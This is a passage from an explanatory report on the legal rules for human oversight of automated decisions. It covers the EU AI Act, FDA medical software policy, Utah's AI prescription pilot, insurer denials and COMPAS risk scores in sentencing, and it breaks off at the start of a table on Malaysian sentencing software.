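The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, finances, reliability or likely behaviour. Risk scores that estimate whether someone will repay a loan, do a job well or reoffend do this, so their providers will rarely be able to use the exception.

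A system can be high-risk because it profiles someone other than the person awaiting a decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses software to find departures from its usual recruitment decisions. The software might otherwise be exempt, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt from the high-risk rules. They must document their reasons before putting a system on the market and register it in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendment kept the registration but reduced the information required. A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into several programs that each seem minor, because the draft treats programs that jointly influence a decision, including linked AI agents, as one system.

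### Why adding a person doesn't help

Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid the rules by requiring a person to confirm every output. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, and a program for ranking job applicants has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter confirms the ranking. Human involvement can help show that the software performs only a minor task, but it isn't enough by itself.

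ESMA takes the same approach to algorithmic trading, but the Pentagon generally exempts a weapon from senior review if an operator selects the targets. The Commission's approach is safer because a provider can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer on paper. If it could, it would have no duty to give that reviewer a usable explanation or a way to stop the system.

Disclaimers may not help much either. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, says that the provider's marketing and documentation are the main evidence of a system's purpose, so terms of service that exclude high-risk uses won't outweigh advertising that promotes them.

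The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for them, and had not published a final version by early December. Even the final version won't be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

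### The new timetable

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the high-risk rules were first due to start. A European Parliament briefing gives the adoption date as 29 May, but according to the Official Journal the Council made its decision on 29 June.

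If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model, so an employer could buy an unchanged hiring program in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include most tools used by courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

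The postponement doesn't cover the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules in Article 6 don't apply until December 2027. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the technical specifications for meeting the Act's general requirements. Under the Act, a provider who follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission requested the standards from two European standards bodies in May 2023, and according to the European Parliament's briefing, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. The others were still in development, so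 providers had no harmonised standard for human oversight.

In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written a guideline on Article 14. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 14 and, since the 2026 amendment, on Article 26.

### When is oversight effective?

The missing standard matters because Article 14 doesn't define "effective" oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is still difficult to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough. Testing compliance will also be complex. For example, an inspector can easily confirm that a stop button works, but it is harder to confirm that the overseer would know when to press it.

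The provision on automation bias is particularly weak. A provider only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and people can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can warn every user about over-reliance, but it can't stop an employer from setting a quota that leaves 30 seconds per application.

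The best defence of the vague wording is that the Act covers very different systems. Article 14 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The FAA can set a pilot's response time in seconds because it tests one kind of machine in well-understood phases of flight. No single response time would suit both a recruiter, who can take a day to reconsider a ranking, and a surgeon whose robot is about to cut.

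This is a good argument against fixed numbers, but it doesn't justify having no test of whether oversight works. A standard could require providers to plant known errors in realistic cases and report how many the overseers caught. The pass mark could be much higher for a surgical robot than for a program that ranks applicants.

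## When may medical software act without a clinician?

US law has no general rule that a clinician must approve what medical software does, and no counterpart to Article 14 of the AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets software act alone if the maker shows that it is reasonably safe and effective for a specific use. A clinician's review matters mostly earlier, in determining whether the software is legally a medical device. If clinicians can check its recommendations for themselves, it may not be one, and then the FDA doesn't review it. Other laws reserve certain decisions for people, notably prescribing drugs and refusing to pay for treatment.

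### Software that a doctor can check

In 2016 Congress excluded some "clinical decision support" software, which helps health professionals choose tests and treatments, from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must meet all four conditions in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The examples below come from the FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

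| Condition | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Reading a potassium result in a patient's record | Measuring a suspected tumour on a scan |
| Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Using a radiologist's written report | Using a stream of readings from a glucose sensor |
| Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Ranking arthritis treatments for a doctor | Calculating an insulin dose for a patient |
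| Lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it | Showing how the patient matches a published guideline | Ranking depression treatments without providing the full studies behind the ranking |

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by explaining what information the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's record. Extensive training data does not replace this explanation. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram is still a device, partly because the doctor can't see which facts most influenced the suggestion.

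The exemption depends on what the maker intends the software to make possible, so the software doesn't become a device when a doctor accepts every suggestion within two seconds. In that case, neither the FDA nor the doctor has checked the recommendation. The risk seems tolerable when software matches a patient to a published guideline, since the doctor can read the guideline. It is greater when a statistical model ranks the treatments, because a plain-language summary doesn't let a doctor work through how the model produced the ranking.

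### The January 2026 revision

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its interpretation of the four conditions, replacing 2022 guidance that many developers considered too strict. The 2022 text, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed as *Clinical Decision Support Software*, relied heavily on concern about automation bias. In it, the FDA argued that a doctor is more likely to accept a single answer as correct than to pick uncritically from a list.

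| Issue | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still fails the third condition, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Makes the software a device | The FDA won't enforce the rules for some scores, such as long-term heart risk |
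| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third and fourth conditions | Discussed under the fourth condition, though the examples still fail both |
| Automation bias | Linked to single answers and to urgency | Linked mainly to urgency |
| Explaining the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as the user needs |

Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision is not fundamental deregulation, since many existing policies remain. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes to the third condition significant and ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They also point out that the FDA made the changes without public comment and can withdraw its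 leniency towards software that gives a single recommendation, because it never said that such software meets the condition.

A weakness of the new policy on single recommendations is that it applies when only one option is clinically appropriate, which the software itself often determines. If the software wrongly rules out the second-best antibiotic, the doctor sees one name and no sign that there was a choice. By contrast, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticizes the FDA for basing its concern about automation bias on a single 2004 paper, written for an aerospace conference. Better medical evidence would help, but the lack of it doesn't show that doctors are immune to automation bias.

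The FDA has barely changed its position on urgent decisions. It presumes that a doctor who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can therefore avoid regulation, while software that predicts one in the next 24 hours is a device. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA doesn't say where between these time frames software becomes a device. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also a device.

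If urgent software is classified as a device, its maker has to satisfy the FDA's safety requirements beforehand. Classification doesn't give the doctor at the bedside any more time, but the requirement makes sense if the doctor can't check the alarm.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

A device can also replace the clinician's judgment entirely. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorized in any field of medicine. The maker, IDx, used the De Novo route (file number DEN180001), which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no existing equivalent.

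Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* describes software that screens for the disease without a clinician having to interpret the images. A member of staff at an ordinary doctor's office photographs each of the patient's eyes twice and sends the pictures to a server. If the image quality is good enough, the software returns one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months.

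IDx tested the system on people who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that 900 people enrolled at ten primary care sites. The staff who operated the system had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded those images without knowing the software's results. The researchers could compare the software's results with the readers' grades for 819 people.

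| Software's result | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The software identified 173 of the 198 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 people without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The trial had recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar, and correcting for this gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The targets, which IDx had discussed with the FDA, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

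Both results met their targets, but sensitivity did so narrowly. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. Another 40 people had no expert grade, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The software did catch all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. In earlier studies cited in the paper, eye doctors who examined patients directly found between 33% and 73% of cases. Abràmoff founded IDx and had an interest in the outcome, though the independent grading gives some protection against bias.

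Sensitivity matters much more for safety than specificity. The 25 people whom the software missed are told to come back in a year, and nobody is likely to examine their eyes before then. The 65 people whom it referred unnecessarily will see an eye specialist, who can correct the mistake.

The FDA also limited the system to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera, according to the agency's decision summary, which appears in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. If the system can't produce a result, the clinic must retest the patient or refer them. The label includes a warning that the system doesn't look for other eye diseases. In the trial, it didn't flag six of the 11 people with a feature that can indicate glaucoma. An eye doctor checking for retinopathy might have noticed that feature.

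IDx accepted liability for the software's diagnostic errors when clinics use it according to the label, and it bought malpractice insurance. The FDA didn't require this. Since 2019, the American Medical Association has called on developers of autonomous systems to accept such liability, because they are in the best position to manage the risk. That seems right for IDx-DR, since a family doctor who isn't trained to read retinal photographs can't spot a wrong result. A clinic would still be liable for ignoring a correct referral.

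### Insulin every five minutes

An automated insulin system uses an algorithm to adjust the dose from an insulin pump, based on readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. The FDA approved the first such system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. Unlike IDx-DR, which makes one decision per visit, a system that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day, many while the patient is asleep, so a clinician couldn't approve each one.

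People control the system mostly by setting limits in advance. In Tandem's Control-IQ, which the FDA authorized in 2019, the clinician and patient program a basic rate of insulin and the patient's sensitivity to it. The algorithm predicts the patient's glucose level 30 minutes ahead. It gives more insulin if the predicted level is above 160 milligrams per decilitre, gives less if it is below 112.5, and stops the basic supply if it is below 70. It can also give an extra dose if it predicts a level above 180, but at most once an hour and only 60% of the amount its formula suggests. If the sensor's readings stop for 20 minutes, the pump returns to the programmed rate.

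The patient is on the loop, because they can switch the automation off and alarms alert them to dangerous glucose levels. They also have to enter their meals, because insulin works too slowly for the pump to wait until glucose rises. In a six-month trial of Control-IQ with 168 people, published in 2019, those who used it raised their time in a healthy glucose range from 61% to 71%. The comparison group, who had a sensor and pump without the automation, stayed at 59%. The difference is about 2.6 hours a day.

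An insulin pump with good dosing limits can still fail in other ways. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that repeatedly crashed and restarted, which could drain the pump's battery and stop insulin delivery. The FDA had received reports of 224 injuries. The dosing algorithm wasn't at fault, and a patient watching only their glucose level might not have noticed the problem until the pump shut down.

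### Changing a model after authorization

A maker generally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2018, IDx had to write a protocol defining which changes were large enough to require it. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that the FDA cleared a later version through a new submission in June 2022. This process is slow for models that developers could improve every few months.

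The alternative is a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA reviews together with the device. The first plans appeared in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress explicitly authorized them in December 2022. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks. It can then release updates that fit the plan without asking the FDA again. A change that doesn't fit the plan, or that gives the device a new purpose, may need a new submission.

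For example, a plan might let the maker of an eye-screening model retrain it on new photographs, provided that each new version's sensitivity on a fixed set of test cases is at least 87%. If the plan instead required only that each version come within one percentage point of the previous one, five updates could lower sensitivity by five points without breaking the rule.

A change plan sets in advance a limit on how much the software may change, unlike the rules on retrained trading algorithms and modified weapons. The developer proposes the limit for a particular product, and the regulator approves it. This works well as long as the test cases still resemble the patients clinics see.

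### Prescriptions and open-ended answers

Prescribing is legally harder to automate because federal and state law reserve it for licensed practitioners. In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act, which would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if a state permitted it and the FDA had authorized the software.

In January 2026, without waiting for Congress, Utah announced a program that lets AI legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first such program approved by a state. Utah relaxed its own rules for the company Doctronic, whose system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription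 Renewals* (2026). The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment.

According to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, a physician must review renewals for the pilot's first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards, when the patient may already have the pills. Throughout the pilot, pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician.

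Results from the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah came out in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reported. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. A physician might disagree only because they wanted a blood test first, so a disagreement doesn't mean the renewal would have hurt anyone. But in the second phase, nobody would be required to stop those 65 before they reached the pharmacy. The figures also came from Doctronic's own physicians, who may have agreed too readily with a recommendation already in front of them. The state has begun an independent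 review, which should provide better evidence than the first results.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend its AI prescription-renewal pilot. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reported that board members said they had been blindsided. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. That adequately answers the concern about the first phase, but not the second. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also considers whether to require access to a patient's existing health record. Such access could matter more than another reviewer, because a physician can't catch a dangerous drug combination without seeing both drugs listed.

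A state can't exempt a company from federal device law, and the FDA hasn't settled how it will treat software that produces open-ended answers. IDx-DR can give only a few possible outputs, so a trial can test them all, but no trial can test every answer a generative model might write. MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

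In August the FDA published a discussion paper that proposes judging the risk of these devices by what the software does and the consequences of an error. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* lists four levels of activity: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is released in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Covington points out that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level would need.

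The paper has no legal effect. Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the paper had drawn hundreds of comments from patients, health providers and companies. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, which states have traditionally regulated through licensing.

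### Refusing to pay for care

Insurers use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. These decisions can determine whether a patient gets care at all. The FDA doesn't regulate them, but the law does require a person to approve them before they take effect.

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover people on Medicare, mostly those aged 65 and over. Since January 2024, a federal rule (42 CFR 422.101) has required these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A separate provision (42 CFR 422.566) requires a physician or another health professional with relevant expertise to review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

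The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 how this applies to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need a nursing home after surgery, but it can't end payment on day 14 just because the software predicted 14 days. The plan has to check whether this patient has recovered enough to leave.

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, goes further by barring insurers' software from decisions that "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software also can't rely solely on data about groups of patients. The ban doesn't mention automatic approvals, but the law reserves determinations of medical necessity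 for professionals in general terms, so it is less clear whether software may approve care on its own. The law doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules.

Neither the Medicare rule nor the California rule sets a minimum time for review. Their deadlines protect patients from waiting too long. A Medicare Advantage plan generally has seven days to decide a standard request for approval, and a California insurer has five business days. A reviewer could meet either deadline while spending only seconds on each case. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the process covered simple, low-cost tests and sped up payment. Even if the process suited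 those tests, 1.2 seconds isn't enough to read a patient's clinical notes, and a plan that worked this way would struggle to show that it had followed either rule.

In January 2026, traditional Medicare began its own experiment in six states, where companies use AI to help screen requests for certain services. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request doesn't qualify. CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from care it doesn't fund. This gives the companies a reason to deny borderline requests, and the clinicians they employ are supposed to resist that pressure.

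### How the EU classifies medical software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption like the American one for advice that a doctor can check. Its Rule 11 classifies software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment by the harm those decisions could cause.

| Worst likely effect of the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible harm to health | III |
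| Serious harm to health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

An independent body must assess devices in all three classes before sale. Another rule in the regulation puts closed-loop treatment systems, which can include automated insulin delivery, in class III. A program that ranks treatments for a doctor could therefore be unregulated in the United States and need an outside assessment in the EU. The European approach does not rely on a review that the doctor may never carry out, but it also places a burden on makers of fairly simple tools.

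The outside assessment also brings medical AI under the AI Act's high-risk rules. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed sparing device makers this overlap with device law. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to the part of the Act that leaves most requirements to sector law, but it left medical devices where they were. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) criticizes this on behalf of the technology industry. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* also interprets the amendment as keeping medical devices under the high-risk rules. Makers will therefore have to meet Article 14 as well as device law, unless the Commission limits the overlap.

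### Who is accountable

The maker is responsible to the FDA for a device's design, labelling and updates, even if it builds the device on another company's AI model. The FDA kept this principle in its 2026 paper. Patients can sometimes sue the maker too. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review, so a patient may have fewer claims against the maker of a high-risk device than against the maker of a simpler one.

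Clinicians are liable for malpractice if they fall below the standard of care, whether or not they used software. They are particularly exposed when they use exempt software, because the exemption assumes that they rely on their own judgment. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards likewise said that physicians are responsible for their use of AI. Holding doctors responsible is fair if they can see the guideline and have ten minutes to read it, but much less fair if the hospital has bought a complex tool and allows two minutes per patient.

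The hospital may be liable for choosing unsuitable software, failing to train staff or using a device outside its label. An insurer that refuses payment is responsible for complying with the coverage rules, even if an outside company supplied the algorithm. In Utah, Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance that covers its AI system. This gives an injured patient someone to claim against, but the system has no medical licence that a licensing board could suspend.

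## May a judge rely on a computer's risk score in sentencing?

Judges in many US states may consider a computer's estimate of how likely an offender is to commit another crime, but they must decide the sentence themselves, and nobody goes to prison until they do. The leading case lets judges consider a score from a secret formula. US medical law is more demanding, because it exempts advice software from device rules only if a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations.

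### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided that case, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, in July 2016. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any role in the shooting and pleaded guilty to the less serious charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider them.

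Before sentencing, the judge received a presentence report on Loomis's background. It included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial risk, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

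He asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

| Loomis's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He couldn't check the score's accuracy, because Northpointe kept the formula secret | He could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, and argue that the score was wrong |
| The score described a group, so his sentence wasn't individual | The judge could weigh the score alongside facts about Loomis himself |
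| COMPAS took his sex into account | This made the predictions more accurate, and he hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex |

The first answer is the weakest. Loomis could have objected if the report's count of 12 previous arrests was wrong, but he could not find out how much those arrests had raised his score or whether the formula gave them too much weight.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score can help a judge identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, or set the conditions of probation. It can also help a judge decide whether an offender could live safely in the community under supervision, but it can't be the determining factor. The judge must always explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

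These limits are hard to apply. A judge who decides that someone can't safely stay in the community will usually send them to prison, so a score that influences the first decision also influences the second. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge said at a later hearing that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. That may be true, but people are bad at knowing what influenced them, and a judge defending a sentence has an obvious reason to say so.

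In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeal court reading a transcript would struggle to tell which the judge had done.

### From answers to a score

COMPAS uses an offender's criminal file and an interview. It weights each factor and combines them into a raw score. Northpointe has disclosed that criminal history counts most and that factors such as drug use and criminal associates count less, but it treats the weights as a trade secret.

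The program then ranks the raw score against those of a comparison group and reports the result on a scale from one to ten. An eight means the offender scored higher than about 70% of the group, but a judge could easily misread it as an 80% chance of reoffending. The same answers could produce a different score if Northpointe changed the comparison group.

Wisconsin's corrections department explained that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and had a history of failing on supervision would score medium or high on the violence scale without ever having committed a violent offence. The department expected its own staff to disagree with about 10% of the scores.

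The trial judge in Loomis's case said the COMPAS score had corroborated the other evidence. But COMPAS draws mostly on criminal history, which the judge had already considered, so the score added little independent support.

Studies of the program's accuracy have had mixed results. A 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's offenders. A second Californian study, in 2010, found that the general reoffending scale had an AUC of 0.70, which met the conventional standard for such tools, but the violence scale fell short. An AUC of 0.70 means that if you randomly pick one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the first has the higher score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

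The best-known dispute concerns race. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' later records. Among defendants who didn't reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

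Northpointe replied that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone. By that measure COMPAS did reasonably well, because 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with higher-risk ratings went on to reoffend.

Both sides' figures can be right. Suppose a tool is equally reliable for two groups of 1,000 people, so that 60% of those it labels high risk in each group reoffend. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool labels 500 as high risk. It is wrong about 200 of those it labels, or 40% of the 500 people who don't reoffend. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the tool labels 200 as high risk. It is wrong about 80, or 11% of the 700 who don't reoffend. When reoffending rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalize all of these measures. The recorded rates may also be misleading, because they count only people the police catch.

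### Can a warning correct a secret formula?

The Wisconsin Supreme Court required presentence reports that include COMPAS scores to state the limits on their use, along with five cautions:

- Northpointe has kept secret how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
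- The program compares offenders with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring and updating.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The limits on use are workable because a judge can obey an instruction not to lengthen a sentence because of a score without knowing how COMPAS calculated it. The cautions about accuracy are much less useful. Suppose a Black offender has a score of eight. The warning gives the judge a reason to doubt the score, but no way to tell whether it should have been seven or four. By Northpointe's measure of fairness, it may need no correction. The judge can only ignore the score, accept it or guess how much to adjust it.

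Local results would help more. A report could show, for example, that of 400 Wisconsin offenders with the same score, 160 committed a new offence within three years, and give the figures by race. The state could collect this information without learning the formula behind the score.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who also wrote separately, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also admitted that the Supreme Court didn't understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. A trial judge with a full day of hearings is unlikely to understand the tool any better.

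Canada has put more of the burden on the agency that uses the tool. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a Métis prisoner challenged psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess inmates. The service had known for years of concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous people, but hadn't checked. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this failure breached the service's statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate, and that Ewert didn't have to prove the tools were biased.

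This is a better approach than Wisconsin's, because a prison service, unlike a judge, can commission a validation study. But the ruling interpreted a statute on prisons and doesn't govern sentencing, and the court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The court declared that the service had broken the law, which didn't by itself cancel any of his scores.

### Laws that reserve the decision to a person

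Since 1 July 2025, Virginia law has required the judge or other responsible official to make every decision from pretrial detention and prosecution to sentencing and parole. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) prohibits making any of these decisions "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

The bill as first introduced in the Virginia General Assembly defined human oversight as a process in which a qualified person reviews and approves a tool's output. According to VPAP (2025), a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics, the version that passed the House barred a tool's recommendation from being the "sole basis" for a decision. The final law contains neither provision. It rules out automatic sentencing but does little to keep judges from trusting a tool too much, because a judge who adopted every recommendation would still be involved in every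 decision.

The statute also makes a tool's recommendations subject to "any challenge or objection permitted by law". This preserves existing rights but doesn't create new ones, such as a right to inspect the formula.

Court policies on AI mostly address generative AI, which can draft or summarize documents, rather than risk scores. *Authorized Use of Artificial Intelligence in Virginia's Judicial System* prohibits systems that decide without a human but otherwise deals with generative AI. Illinois adopted a policy in January 2025 that holds judges responsible for their decisions whatever technology they use. California told its courts in 2025 to adopt rules if they allow generative AI. A court could follow such a policy and still receive a COMPAS risk score in every presentence report.

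China's Supreme People's Court took a firmer position in its 2022 *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Under the Opinions, AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however advanced it becomes. Its results are only for reference, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. But the Opinions also encourage courts to use AI to flag rulings that deviate from the usual pattern. Judges who expect a supervisor to ask about every unusual sentence have a reason to stay close to the norm, even if the decision is formally theirs. The Opinions are guidance, and the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford notes that China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings.

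### The EU's rules for courts

The EU AI Act allows judges to use AI but treats some of the AI tools they use as high-risk. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples.

| High-risk | Generally not high-risk |
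|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment from the case file | Transcribing a hearing |
| Selecting precedents by analysing the facts of a case | Searching case law by keyword |
| Suggesting text for a decision, based on the outcomes of similar cases | Pointing out factual questions that a judge's finished draft doesn't address |

None of these examples is a reoffending score. A tool like COMPAS could fall under this entry if a judge used it to assess an offender. A separate entry covers tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, and the Act defines those authorities to include bodies that carry out criminal penalties.

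The classification can also depend on who commissioned an assessment. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that a court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, while an expert for one of the parties is not. If two psychologists used similar software on the same defendant, the justice entry could therefore cover only the tool used by the court's psychologist. This is awkward because the judge may find the other report more persuasive.

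Recital 61 of the Act states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. The binding rule is Article 14, which won't apply to these tools until December 2027.

An older law, Article 11 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, already restricts automated decisions by police, prosecutors and other criminal justice authorities. The UK's legislation website reproduces the article as *Automated individual decision-making* (2020). EU countries must prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorizes such decisions and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. The prohibition doesn't cover a score that a judge genuinely weighs with other evidence.

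Article 11 also prohibits profiling that results in discrimination based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. This prohibition isn't limited to solely automated decisions, so it could matter more for risk scores. But it doesn't specify whether to test for discrimination with ProPublica's measure or Northpointe's.

### Malaysia's recommended sentences

Malaysian courts have gone further than Wisconsin's by using software that recommends the sentence itself. A magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, first used it in February 2020, and courts in Peninsular Malaysia began to introduce a version in 2021. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), judges there enter details such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the amount of any drugs. The software then suggests a non-binding range based on past sentences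 in comparable cases.

| Case | Recommendation | Sentence | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
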